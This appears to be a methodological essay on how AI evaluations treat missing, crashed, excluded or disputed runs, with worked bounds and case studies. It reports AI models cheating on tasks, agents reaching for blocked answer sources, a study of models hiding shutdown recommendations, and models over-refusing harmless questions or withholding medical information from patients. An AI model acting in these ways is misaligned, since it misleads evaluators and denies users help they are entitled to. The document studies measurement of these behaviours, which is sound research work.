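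Running out of memory is easier to judge if the evaluator fixed the limit beforehand. Peng and Wang allow each program 2 GB of memory and one processor, and a program that exceeds these limits fails. The model's starting program had to run under the same limits, so exceeding them is a flaw in the new code.

A program that runs out of memory on a shared server may have crashed because another job was using the memory. The evaluator can check by running the same program again in a clean container with the same memory limit. This doesn't give the model a second attempt, because the model writes no new code. If the program crashes again, the code is probably at fault.

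Rejections by a provider are harder to classify. Four of Singh and Vempati's calls to Sarvam-105B returned an error code and no text. When they repeated the calls with the same prompts and settings, they got responses. The original requests had therefore been acceptable, which suggests a temporary fault. They disclose the four repeats and describe them as new measurements, because the provider can return different text for the same request.

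Alseelawi and Aljumaily found that the more safety-restricted version of a new model family kept refusing harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, which it classified as policy violations. It answered all the questions in standard Arabic. The researchers counted the refusals as failures and also reported them separately.

Persistence alone does not show who is at fault, because SecEval's rejections were also persistent and the evaluator's own setting caused them. The error message is better evidence. SecEval's errors were for an invalid token limit, whereas the Iraqi questions were rejected under a content policy.

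How to score a refusal also depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about users' experience, a refusal counts against the product, but it is weak evidence that the model doesn't know the word. In Inspect, the result can depend on how the provider delivers the refusal. A refusal sent as text counts as zero if the scorer detects it, but if the refusal arrives as an API error, the sample may drop out of the denominator.

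Excluding runs for agent misconduct raises a similar problem. Dong and colleagues block access to the publications their tasks come from. If an agent tries to reach a blocked source, they flag the run and do not count its result, even though the equipment worked as intended and the agent broke a rule. An agent that looks for the answer mainly on tasks it cannot solve could raise its average because those runs are excluded. Scoring them as failures would remove that advantage.

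Long outputs can also make the harness crash. The model produced the long output, but the harness should have handled it, so both contributed to the crash. If the evaluator excludes these runs, the score covers only the tasks on which the model was brief. A retry may succeed because the model happens to write less.

A better solution is to set a length limit that the harness can handle, cut off replies there and score what the model has written. *Async-RBench* caps each reply at 16,384 tokens. Singh and Vempati also limit length and record which responses are cut off, but their limits range from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so some models are allowed shorter replies than others.

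Alseelawi and Aljumaily give each model 2,048 tokens at first and retry an empty reply with 8,192. A model that ran out of tokens before answering therefore gets four times as many, while a model that answered wrongly within 2,048 gets no retry. The same rule applies to every system, and each use is logged. Giving every model 8,192 tokens from the start would have avoided this difference.

### How a retry becomes a second chance

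Retrying every failure would obviously inflate a score. If a model succeeds on half of its attempts and the evaluator reruns each failed run once, the reported rate rises to 75%. In general, a model with success probability p reaches

1 − (1 − p)²

because it now fails only if both attempts fail. Few evaluators would do this openly, but a weaker form of the same bias can arise by accident.

Suppose again that a model succeeds on half of 1,000 runs, with the same chance on every task. This time, crashes happen only in runs that would have failed, because struggling agents keep trying and fill up their logs. One in five of those runs crashes, so the evaluator sees 500 successes, 400 failures and 100 crashes.

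Leaving out the crashes gives 500 successes out of 900 runs, or 55.6%, although the true rate is 50%. The evaluator then reruns the 100 crashed runs. On average, 50 succeed, 40 fail and 10 crash again, which brings the total to 550 successes out of 990 scored runs, still 55.6%. The reruns raise coverage from 90% to 99% without removing any of the bias. Counting the original crashes as failures would have given the correct 50%, but it gave a rate five points too low when the network fault was random.

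Several rules keep the bias small. Most importantly, evaluators should decide whether to rerun based on faults in the log, not the score. The new attempt should replace the old one whatever its result, as *Async-RBench* requires. It also helps to cap the number of replacements, as Zhu and Wang do by allowing only one. Evaluators should keep the original record, as Peng and Wang do, so that others can check the decision.

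If the fault came after the model had finished, the evaluator should keep the model's answer, as Berriche and colleagues recommend, and repeat only the grading. With automatic retries turned on, Inspect can instead rerun the whole sample when a request to the grader fails, so the tested model writes a new answer. A right answer may then replace a wrong one because the grader's connection failed.

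Even an evaluator who followed all these rules would have reported 55.6% in the example, because the crashes were real and logged. Comparing retried samples with the rest, as the UK AI Security Institute advises, would not have exposed the problem either, because 50 of the 90 reruns that received a score succeeded, which is also 55.6%. The comparison works only if the crashes are concentrated on tasks that are easier or harder than average.

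The crashed runs themselves provide better evidence. Evaluators can read their logs to see whether the agent was making progress, or use Inspect's option to score the partial work. In the example, all 100 crashed runs would probably score zero, bringing the rate back to 50%. But with the random network fault, scoring partial work would also give a zero to runs that were heading for a correct answer.

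## How much the choice of denominator changes a result

In the invented examples, leaving out the 100 lost runs gave the correct rate of 50% when a network fault had crashed runs at random, but 55.6% when the only runs that crashed were ones that would have failed anyway. Whether an exclusion distorts a result therefore depends on how the unscored runs would have turned out.

### The error from leaving runs out

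Let S be the success rate of the scored runs and m the share of all runs that are missing. Let M be the success rate that the missing runs would have had if nothing had stopped them. The full rate F, which the evaluator would have seen with no losses, is a weighted average of S and M:

F = (1 − m)S + mM

Subtracting F from S gives the error from leaving the missing runs out:

S − F = m(S − M)

The scored rate minus the full rate equals the share of runs that are missing times the difference between the success rates of scored and missing runs. In the crash example, 10% of runs are missing, the scored runs have a success rate of 55.6%, and the missing runs have a success rate of zero, so the scored rate is 5.6 percentage points too high.

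The error is the share of runs lost multiplied by the difference in success rate between the lost runs and the others, so it is small if either factor is small. Losing 2% of the runs can't move a rate by more than two points, however unusual those runs are. The rate doesn't change even when 30% are lost, if those runs would have succeeded as often as the others.

An evaluator knows S and m but not M. Evaluators who leave out the missing runs in effect assume that M equals S, and those who count them as failures assume that M is zero. Either way, they are guessing if they want to measure what a model can do. They can avoid guessing only if the claim defines a lost run as a failure, as a claim about what users receive may do.

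Scores are missing not at random when the chance that a score is missing depends on what it would have been. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that this link can be indirect. Errors that occur at a constant rate over time are more likely to remove long runs than short ones, which biases the result if a run's length is related to its outcome.

Suppose that half of 1,000 runs take one hour and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half take four hours and succeed 20% of the time. The success rate across all 1,000 runs is 50%. If the connection has a 5% chance of failing in each hour, the evaluator loses about 25 short runs and 93 long ones. The remaining runs succeed 52.3% of the time, so excluding the lost runs raises the score by 2.3 points, even though the connection failures had nothing to do with the answers.

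### Worst-case bounds

Even with no information about the missing runs, an evaluator knows that M lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into the formula for F gives the lowest and highest possible full rates:

(1 − m)S ≤ F ≤ (1 − m)S + m

The lower bound is the number of successes divided by the total number of runs. The upper bound also counts the missing runs as successes. The invented team had 95 successes in 200 planned cells and ten cells without a score, so its full rate is between 47.5% and 52.5%. Zhu and Wang plan the same kind of calculation for missing power readings.

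The distance between the bounds is always m, the missing share. Unlike the width of a confidence interval, this distance doesn't shrink with more runs unless the evaluator loses a smaller share of them. The bounds leave out sampling error, so a paper that reports them still needs a confidence interval.

Bounds are most useful for checking a comparison. Suppose Model A finishes all 100 of its runs and succeeds in 60. Model B also starts 100 runs, but only 80 are scored, and 54 of those succeed. Model B's scored rate is 67.5%, which looks better than Model A's 60%. The table shows how the comparison depends on Model B's 20 missing runs.

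| Success rate of B's missing runs | B's full rate | Higher full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | Model A |
| 30% | 60% | Neither |
| 67.5%, the same as its scored runs | 67.5% | Model B |
| 100% | 74% | Model B |

Model A would lead only if Model B's missing runs would have succeeded less than 30% of the time, under half the rate of its scored runs. The counts alone can't establish that rate, so they don't determine the ranking. A rate that low is hard to believe if a server was down when those runs started, but quite plausible if they crashed after hours of unsuccessful work.

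Sampling error makes this ranking doubtful anyway, because the difference of 7.5 points has a standard error of about 7.2 points if the runs are independent. If Model A had lost runs too, the range of possible differences would be as wide as the two models' shares of missing runs added together.

### Exclusions that hardly matter

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, each based on a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model edits the code, and unit tests check the result. The research organisation Epoch AI uses only 484 of the tasks. Its description of how it runs the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, explains that the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems, typically because their tests need network access or a project's version conflicts with the software it depends on.

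Epoch AI excludes the same 16 tasks for every model it tests, so a model's behavior can't affect which scores are missing. The excluded tasks could still be unusually easy or hard, so Epoch AI checked GPT-5 Mini's results on a leaderboard that covers all 500 tasks. The model scored 59.9% on the full set and would have scored 59.8% without the 16 tasks.

The identity shows how similar the excluded tasks were to the included ones. With 3.2% of tasks missing and a difference of 0.1 points, GPT-5 Mini must have solved about 63% of the excluded tasks, or between 60% and 66% allowing for rounding. This is only one model, but Epoch AI gives 3.2 points as the largest possible difference for any model. A difference that large would require a model to solve all 484 included tasks and none of the 16 excluded ones, which is unlikely because models on the leaderboard had already solved 11 of those 16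 at least once each. If a model solves 59.8% of the included tasks, its rate on the full set must lie between 57.9% and 61.1%.

Comparisons between developers are less reliable because developers have excluded different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The excluded tasks are 4.6% and 2.2% of the full 500, so the difference between the two models on all 500 could fall within a range 6.8 points wide. This uncertainty matters much more when one model leads by two points than when it leads by 20. Anthropic removed the problem for its later models by fixing the faulty tasks and using all 500.

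Tasks kept in the denominator can cause more problems than tasks left out. Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks contain errors and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Järviniemi and colleagues lost a larger share of their data but investigated the causes. They tested 23 models in 11 simulated settings that gave the models a chance to act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. They collected 628,653 samples and classified 132,669 (21.1%) as unsanctioned behaviour. About 6% of samples failed to complete, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded after automatic retries.

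If the 628,653 samples are those that finished, the full rate is between 19.8% and 25.8%. The error messages support a much narrower range. More than 95% of the failures came from outside infrastructure, such as the step that fetches the key for a model's API. For a short period every new run failed, and then the failures stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that most of the lost runs had stopped before the model produced any output, so its behaviour could not have caused those losses.

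If that holds for 95% of the failures, only about 0.3% of all samples remain in doubt, and the range shrinks to between 21.0% and 21.3%. The researchers also randomized features of each scenario, such as whether the AI was under threat, so a brief outage would have removed a random mix of scenarios. The estimated effects of those features should therefore be unbiased, though based on slightly less data.

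The bounds are much less reassuring for rare behaviour. GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 793 samples from one of the settings, but if 6% of the runs there also went missing, the rate could be as high as about 6%. Claiming that a behaviour is very rare therefore requires good evidence about why runs failed, even when few did. The evidence here comes from scanning error messages and inspecting some by hand, which is weaker than repeating the failed runs but much better than assuming the failures were harmless.

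### Exclusions that may matter

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested whether models identify the same structure in a written prompt, such as its rules and conditions, when they read it again. The paper measured agreement between two answers by dividing the number of items they share by the number of items that appear in either, so identical answers score 1 and answers with nothing in common score 0.

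One of Sarkar's experiments planned 627 outputs, from 11 models, 19 prompts and three repetitions, but only 557 arrived. He describes the other 70 as "not missing at random" because a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. The losses therefore cluster in certain models, but that alone doesn't show whether the missing answers would have agreed more or less than the others.

The same bounds apply to any score between 0 and 1, including agreement between answers. Measuring agreement takes at least two outputs, and 196 of the 209 combinations of model and prompt had them. Their mean agreement was 0.22. If the other 13 had all scored 0, the mean would be 0.21, and if they had all scored 1, it would be 0.27. In an earlier experiment on prompts with labelled structure, the models' average agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.96. The missing combinations therefore cannot explain why agreement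 was so much lower on the unlabelled prompts, although the prompts and most of the models also changed between the experiments.

Missing runs distort comparisons between individual models much more. In the earlier experiment, MiniMax-M2.1 came first with an average of 0.96 over three prompts, and MiniMax-M2.7 came sixth with an average of 0.70 over six. Only two prompts count toward both averages, and both models scored a perfect 1 on each.

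The whole gap therefore comes from prompts that only one of the models completed. MiniMax-M2.1 has one such prompt, with a score of about 0.9, and MiniMax-M2.7 has four, which average about 0.55. Nobody knows how MiniMax-M2.1 would have scored on those four, so the comparison is uninformative, as Sarkar says.

Restricting the comparison to shared prompts works better for two other models in the same experiment. On the 18 prompts that both completed, the larger version of gpt-oss averaged 0.39 and the smaller version averaged 0.77, so the choice of prompts can't explain the gap.

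A model can also disappear from a study. DeepSeek-V3.1 returned nothing in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar first explained this by saying the model was inaccessible, but withdrew that explanation when he found that a time limit in his own software was the most likely cause. The provider has since retired the model, so he can no longer test this.

### When every cell has a score

Interruptions can matter even when coverage is full. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write software for playing the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players must work out the rules for themselves. Each model revised its software twice after seeing results from five development games. The researchers also tested every version on 20 other games without giving the model feedback on them. The design had 2,025 cells, one for each combination of 27 separate software projects,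 three versions and 25 games.

Filling those cells took 2,130 attempts. Of the 105 extra attempts, 49 ended in provider failures, 11 were blocked, and 45 were incomplete with no recorded reason. Each cell ended up with exactly one clean attempt, and there is no sign in the records that anyone chose the higher of two completed scores. Some interrupted games resumed from saved progress, but 17 of the final scores came from games restarted from the beginning, in which the model could act differently than before.

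Lehmann and Vahdati tested whether revisions helped more on the development games than on the others. Between the first and last versions, scores rose by 8.42 points on the development games and 2.80 on the rest, a gap of 5.62 points with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77. When they left out games affected by interruptions, the gap fell to 4.21 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 8.87.

The second interval just includes zero, so a reader who cares only about statistical significance would draw a different conclusion. But the two intervals overlap almost entirely, and the estimate remains positive. Only 63 of the 2,025 cells needed more than one attempt. They can still change the result by 1.4 points because each project's development score averages just five games, so removing one game removes a fifth of the evidence.

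Other choices change the result more. Leaving out one development game at a time gives gaps between 3.02 and 7.84 points. The analysis without interrupted games also discards valid scores, so it isn't necessarily closer to the truth than the original. It does show how much the conclusion depends on those games. In this case, the size of the gap is less certain than the main interval suggests.

The same study also shows how to check for a pattern in missing data. Lehmann and Vahdati wanted to relate the models' planning to their later results, but could observe the planning stage in only 27 of 54 revisions, so they compared those revisions with the rest. The revisions with no visible planning added 1,147 lines of code on average, against 414 for the others. They included all the revisions by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and none by GPT-6 Astra. Lehmann and Vahdati decided not to draw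 any conclusion about planning. An evaluator with missing scores can make the same comparison using task difficulty, run length or model, which are still known when a score is missing.

### When the missing share is large

*Benchmarks as Software* excludes roughly 27% of Terminal-Bench trials from its analysis of why agents fail. This filter makes sense because a trial that never started provides little evidence about how agents fail. But if someone used the same filter to calculate a success rate, the lower and upper bounds on the rate across all trials would be about 27 points apart. A scored rate of 50% would be compatible with a rate across all trials anywhere from 36.5% to 63.5%.

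The 27% combines several kinds of fault. An authentication error or a setup timeout stops a trial before the agent has done anything, so it is probably unrelated to the agent's ability. A sandbox can crash later, perhaps because of a command the agent ran. If, say, 20 of the 27 points came from setup faults, only seven would remain in serious doubt. Counts by agent would also help, because a fault distorts a ranking less when it affects all agents equally than when it mainly affects one.

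In a small trial reported in *SHOWTELLARENA* (Garg, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the share of attempts without a grade is large enough to decide the ranking. Garg and colleagues demonstrated office tasks, such as handling customer returns, to three AI products with spoken explanations, then quizzed each product on what it had been shown. All three products attempted 28 of the cases. Only 12 of Claude's 56 attempts received a grade, and Garg and colleagues counted the other 44 as zero.

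| Product | Graded attempts | Score with incomplete attempts as zero | Score over graded attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackett | 83 of 83 | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Codex | 32 of 32 | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| Claude | 12 of 56 | 16.7% | about 78% |

The last column follows from the published figures because Claude had two attempts at every case. Claude is far behind Codex in one column and far ahead in the other. Its worst-case range, from 16.7% to about 95%, includes both rivals' scores. If Claude's 44 missing attempts had averaged about 49%, it would have matched Codex.

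Each figure is useful for a different purpose. A prospective buyer needs to know that the product usually failed to reach the end of the quiz, and the 16.7% reflects that. For judging how well it understands a lesson, there are only 12 attempts to go on. Those may have been the easier cases, and the identity can't be used to check whether they were.

The products' figures are not strictly comparable either, because the selection rules differed. Garg and colleagues left out some incomplete Codex attempts instead of counting them as zero. One had only empty answers, and counting it as zero lowers Codex's score from 55.4% to 54.5%. Five others had problems with the recording of the lesson, so a zero would have penalised Codex for a lesson it may not have received properly. Garg and colleagues, who develop Brackett, call the results exploratory and warn against reading them as a product ranking.

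### Finished runs with a disputed result

Evaluators can disagree about what a run shows even after it has finished and received a verdict. The scored rate then has the same problem as when runs are missing, because the true result of some runs is in doubt even though the file contains a number for every run.

Faulty tests are one cause. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that led to repairs in 28 of its 89 tasks. In one task, agents had to write a single file that works as a program in both C and Python. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after the repair. The tests for this and similar tasks had often rejected valid solutions.

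Faults can also raise a score. On a task that involved fixing a document's layout, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% after the fault was repaired. A broken environment had left the checking program with no correct version to compare against, so it accepted outputs that the repaired program rejects. Across the 19 agents in the study, the repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places. None of these errors would show up in a count of missing runs.

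Evaluators can detect many such faults by running a known correct solution under the same conditions as the agents' attempts. If it fails, the task or the equipment is at fault. This does not catch tests that are too narrow, because the known solution may pass while a different valid solution fails. To find such tests, someone has to read the rejected work.

Timeouts are harder, because the agent may have been on the right track. On the repaired version of Terminal-Bench, timeouts made up more than half of all failed trials. The researchers then gave agents up to 32 times the original time limit. At the original limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in the Codex harness than in the Terminus-2 harness, but the gap closed with the longer limit. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap fell from 30 points to 5.

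Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. The original verdicts are correct about what an agent can do within the normal time limit but misleading about what it can do at all. Excluding the timeouts would not have fixed this, because it would have removed mainly the tasks on which the agent was slow.

Cheating produces the widest disagreement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

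| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

Each of the three treatments assumes a different value of M in the identity. Counting the runs as failures sets M to 0, and counting them as successes sets it to 1. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on them as on its other runs of similar length. That assumption is generous if the model cheats mainly when it cannot solve a task.

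The largest figure is more than 23 times the smallest, partly because of the choice of unit. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small change in it moves the horizon a long way. Suppose the success rate falls by five percentage points each time task length doubles. Raising it by ten points at every length then moves the crossing point by two doublings, so the horizon becomes four times as long. On such a curve, a rise of about 13 points would move the horizon from 11.3 to 71 hours, and a rise of about 23 points would move it from 11.3 to 270 hours.

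If a claim is about how often a model completes tasks as intended, cheating counts as a failure whether or not the model could have completed the task properly, so no further testing is needed to classify it. Someone who asks for working software and receives a trick that passes the tests has not got what they asked for. Cheating counts as a success only if the claim is about passing the tests by any means.

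If the claim is about what the model could do without cheating, evaluators need more evidence. They can first read the cheating runs, because some may also contain a genuine solution. For the others, they can close the loophole and rerun the tasks. If the model then solves few of them, the lowest figure is close to the truth, and if it solves them at about the same rate as the other tasks, the middle figure is.

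The repeat has to include every run of the affected tasks. Repeating only the cheating runs would give the model a second attempt in those runs, while its honest failures on the same tasks would still count. Closing the loophole may also change how the model approaches the task from the start, so the old honest runs and the new runs would not come from the same test.

Evaluators can settle cases of broken equipment in the same way, by repairing it and repeating the runs. The AI developer Z.ai found that one harness crashed because Terminal-Bench's environments lacked a standard software package. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, Z.ai reported that repairing the environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Evaluators could then measure how much the faults had lowered the model's score, instead of only arguing about whether such crashes should count.

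## Whether development and historical runs may count as evidence

After a repair like Z.ai's, an evaluator has two sets of runs by the same model, from before and after the change. Most projects build up many such sets, because evaluators adjust prompts, harnesses and scorers before the main evaluation and often again after publishing it. Evaluators may want to count some of the older runs because they were expensive and look as informative as the final ones.

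### How runs shape a prompt

Evaluators usually refine a prompt by running a draft on a few tasks, looking at the failures and changing the wording. If the model puts its answer in the middle of a paragraph, for example, they may add a line asking for the answer at the end. They then rerun the same tasks, keep the change if more runs succeed, and turn to the next failure.

Suppose the invented team spent its 60 development runs in six rounds on ten of its 50 tasks. Some of its changes to the prompt fix faults that would affect any task, such as a missing instruction about the reply format. Others help only with these ten, such as a hint about an odd file name that appears in one of them. The team can't tell the two apart by running the ten tasks again, because both raise the score there. It kept each change because it worked on those tasks, so the score on them is not an independent test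 of the prompt.

Leaving the 60 runs out of the results solves only part of the problem. If the team then runs its final prompt on all 50 tasks, the ten development tasks are back in the test. Suppose the final prompt succeeds in 70% of runs on those ten and 45% of runs on the other 40. The average over all tasks is

(10 × 70% + 40 × 45%) / 50 = 50%

This figure includes no development runs, but it is five points higher than the rate on the tasks the team had not worked with. The ten tasks may be easier, but the team can't tell from these runs. If authors write only that they excluded all pilot runs, readers still don't know whether the main runs reused the pilot tasks.

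Pilots can also determine which tasks a benchmark includes. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. Apart from six controls, Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilots. This is a reasonable way to build a stress test, but new runs on these scenarios will probably show more withholding than runs on ordinary medical questions. Gringras therefore limits his statistics to scenarios of this type.

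### Three views of development runs

The strictest policy is to leave development runs out of every denominator, since they don't measure the final set-up. This also prevents selective counting, because a team that decides case by case is more likely to include a pilot that supported its hypothesis than one that didn't. When runs are long, though, the policy wastes a lot of work, because even a harmless one-line change to the prompt disqualifies every earlier session.

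Other evaluators would report these runs as exploratory evidence, labelled as such and kept separate from the main rate. Some findings don't need a denominator. If a model deletes its own log file once during a pilot, that shows it can do so under that prompt, whatever happens in later runs. Development runs also show what kinds of failure occur and how much results vary, which helps other teams plan. However, the label can get lost when someone copies the number from a table into an abstract.

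A third view treats prompt refinement as a proper part of finding out what a model can do. A bad set-up can hide an ability, as it did for Gemma-4 in the cybersecurity audit, and people who rely on a model adjust their prompts too. An evaluator who tests for a dangerous ability with an untuned prompt may conclude that the model lacks it when a few hours of refinement would have revealed it. On this view, refinement is legitimate as long as the evaluator tests the final prompt on fresh tasks. The result then describes the model together with that prompt, so the paper should report how much work went into the prompt. A comparison between models is fair only if the evaluator put similar work into prompting each one.

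With enough fresh tasks, an evaluator can satisfy all three views by refining the prompt freely, publishing the development runs separately and calculating the main rate from new tasks alone. The views conflict when no fresh tasks are left. Rotating the tasks can help if a program writes the prompt, because the program can start again for each part of the benchmark without access to the tasks used for testing. A person who has read the outputs can't start again in this way because they can't forget what they read. Without new tasks, an evaluator can honestly report the final rate only as performance on tasks that shaped the prompt, and it doesn't show how well the prompt works on other tasks.

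### A ledger of 52,988 attempts

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) apply the strict policy to a large project. They wanted to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, and first checked whether its rankings were consistent. In one campaign, they repeated some measurements and found a median correlation of 0.40 between the resulting rankings, below their preregistered minimum of 0.90. In another, they sent 100 requests again, unchanged, at least a day later. The model returned exactly the same ranking for 78 of them, but the plan required 99. Both campaigns ended after missing these thresholds.

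The two campaigns took 52,988 request attempts. Of these, 52,574 received a response, 413 failed in transmission, and one has no recorded outcome because the software counts an attempt just before sending it. Zhu and Zhang give the total in their abstract and add that it measures "audit volume, not sample size". The two main verdicts are based on 31 groups of solutions and 100 pairs of requests.

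The difference comes partly from ordinary work, such as generating the solutions, and partly from batches that went wrong. Zhu and Zhang list eleven exclusion events across the campaigns and their follow-up experiments, with the reason for each and what they did next. The table shows four.

| Excluded batch | What went wrong | What Zhu and Zhang did |
|---|---|---|
| 160 generated solutions | 40 of 80 tasks contained duplicate solutions | Started again with new tasks |
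| 1,817 attempts | The service refused every request | Kept them as a record of the failure |
| 100 calls | A setting never reached the model, so no response was usable | Fixed the fault and froze a new plan |
| 618 attempts | A faulty check allowed sessions too close together | Rewrote the check and restarted |

They deleted nothing, left the costs in the accounts and did not count any of these batches in any denominator. They did not treat disappointing results as defects. They kept all 22 replays with a changed ranking among the 100, even though excluding them would have turned a failed test into a perfect result.

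Someone still had to judge that a batch was defective before excluding it. But most of the faults in the register concern the equipment or the tasks, and a reader can assess them without knowing whether the judge's rankings agreed. The register also shows how often the team started again, which readers could not tell from a final N of 100.

### A pilot inside the main results

Gringras also registered a rule against using pilot data, but departed from it. His main run consists of 3,600 responses, from six models that each answered 60 scenarios ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to score every response with a detailed protocol he calls the structured evaluation, but it scored only 245. The published analysis combines these scores with 540 from Pilot 3, a preliminary run in which the same six models answered 18 of the scenarios five times each.

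The pilot therefore supplies 69% of the 785 structured scores. Its scenarios also carry much more weight than the others, because each contributes 30 scores and each of the others at most six. Gringras checked the effect of this weighting by averaging within scenarios first, and no model's mean changed by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 4.

He discloses the mixture in the abstract and in a table of deviations from the registration. He gives enough detail for readers to see how much several findings depend on the pilot.

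| Finding | From the pilot | From the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Models leave out more for patients than for doctors | 0.365 points, 8 pairs of scenarios | 0.386 points, 14 pairs |
| Claude gives harsher scores than a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 points, 525 responses | 1.02 points, 242 responses |
| Models cover fewer of the sensitive actions for patients | 13.1 percentage points, 398 responses | No data |

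Excluding the pilot would change the average gap between patients and doctors only from 0.38 to 0.386, although the gap would then be based on fewer pairs and on one response per model to each scenario. The disagreement between the judges is larger in the main run than in the pilot. The pilot and the main run cover different scenarios, so comparing them can't show what the pilot scenarios would have given in a new run, but there is no sign that the pilot inflated either result.

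By contrast, all the evidence for the 13.1-point difference on sensitive actions comes from the pilot, so the registered rule would have removed it. Sensitive actions are steps that are medically useful but likely to make a model cautious, such as giving a schedule for reducing a drug. Although the finding appears in the abstract, it should be labeled "exploratory" until someone repeats it on new responses.

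Another check uses the main run alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored all 3,600 responses, and its scores show an average gap of 0.22 between patients and doctors, mostly because of Llama 4. For Claude's responses the gap was 0.06, whereas Claude's scoring of itself gave 0.65. The general finding therefore has support outside the pilot, but the claim that Claude withholds a lot from patients depends on the structured evaluation. Either the change of judge or the change of responses could explain the difference between the two Claude figures.

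Mixing the two runs also caused record-keeping errors. Earlier versions of the paper matched Claude's scores of pilot responses with Gemini's scores of main-run responses, so the judges were assessing different texts. After Gringras matched them correctly, agreement between the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, fell from 0.066 in the previous version to 0.014, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The conclusion still held, but a unique identifier for every response would have prevented the mistake.

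He also lost most of the detailed records for the 245 main-run scores, including the scores for harmful advice. Outsiders can recalculate the finding about sensitive actions because it rests on the pilot, whose records are complete, but they cannot recalculate every result that uses the main run.

### Separating development from the test

Dividing the tasks before anyone refines a prompt avoids these problems. The invented team could use ten tasks for development and seal the other 40, meaning that nobody runs a model on them or reads any output from them. This reduces precision only slightly. With four runs per task and the correlation that Zhou and colleagues measured, the margin of error grows from about 12.5 points for 50 tasks to about 13.9 for 40.

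Closely related tasks have to stay on the same side of the split between development and evaluation. If two coding tasks come from the same bug report, refining a prompt on one gives the team information about the other. The same applies to a patient's and a doctor's version of one medical case. Dividing the runs instead of the tasks doesn't work, because a second run of a development task still tests a task the team used in development.

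In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) altered the internal activity of models to correct bad decisions about tools, such as calling a flight-search tool when the user had not named a departure city. They used 2,556 training questions to identify common errors and the internal changes that might correct them, 548 validation questions to set the thresholds for when to intervene, and another 548 questions for the test. Setting the thresholds required separate questions because choosing the best of several settings also adapts a method to the data.

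A pilot should come before the freeze, because a team can't set a sensible pass mark for something it has never measured. In their campaigns, Zhu and Zhang fixed requirements of 0.90 and 0.99 without first measuring how stable such judges are, and later concluded that no judge of this type could have met them. A pilot of about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of the total, would have shown this. Their failed tests are informative about the judge's instability, but the thresholds could not have distinguished a good judge from a bad one.

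The team then freezes everything that could affect the result, including the prompt, model version, harness, scorer, number of runs, and rules for exclusions and reruns. It can store each file with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them.

Exclusion rules should be set in the freeze because they can reverse a finding. In Gringras's tests, GPT-5.2 sometimes returned an empty response, mostly when the question came from a doctor. His registration excluded empty responses, but the structured evaluation gave each one the worst omission score. With 18 empty responses included, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors than from patients, by 0.52 points, but without them it withholds more from patients, by 0.41. Gringras reports both figures and leaves GPT-5.2 out of the overall average.

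### Opening the sealed tasks

For three of their models, Li and Li fixed the interventions, thresholds and success criteria before opening the test set, and ran each evaluation once. They also fixed 59 random interventions of the same strength for comparison. To pass, an intervention had to meet ten conditions. One was that when the intervention moved the model away from a wrong decision, the model had to reach the right one more than half the time, with the whole confidence interval above 50%.

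Only Qwen3-8B passed, with a rate of 73.1%. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B had rates of 57.8% and 63.0%, but their intervals extended below 50%. Qwen3.5-9B was not tested because it had only 29 correct reference cases and the rule required 30. Many teams would have accepted 29 if the rule had not been frozen.

The same study shows that a frozen rule can still be a poor one. Li and Li had decided to measure damage as the share of all originally correct decisions that the intervention spoiled. They later saw the value of counting only the correct decisions that the intervention touched. For Gemma-2-9B, the intervention spoiled one of the 11 correct decisions it touched, or 9.1%, which is above the 5% tolerance set for the broader measure. Li and Li reported the new figures but kept the frozen rule, which prevented them from choosing a denominator to suit the result. For Qwen3-8B, the intervention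 touched only six correct decisions and spoiled none. Six is too few to show that the intervention is safe, so the verdict of "repair" is weaker than it sounds.

Li and Li separate these three models from four others that they tested under an earlier protocol with a different main measure. They describe a single split of the questions for both groups, so the earlier models' test results could have influenced the later protocol, even though the later models' test results were still unknown. A completely new set of questions would have removed that doubt.

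If the hypothetical team reads the results on its 40 sealed tasks and then improves the prompt, those tasks become development tasks, and the team needs new sealed tasks to test the improved prompt. A single test can still include four runs of each task, as long as the team fixes that number in advance and reports all four.

### When the plan has to change

Faults often appear only after the main runs have begun, as happened in *When the harness decides success*. The researcher wanted to know why one harness for ARC-AGI-3 scored about 63 points higher than another with the same model on four games. The higher-scoring harness sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn. One registered prediction was that this feature would account for at least half of the gap. The researcher fixed the plan before the first paid run and kept pilot runs out of every analysis.

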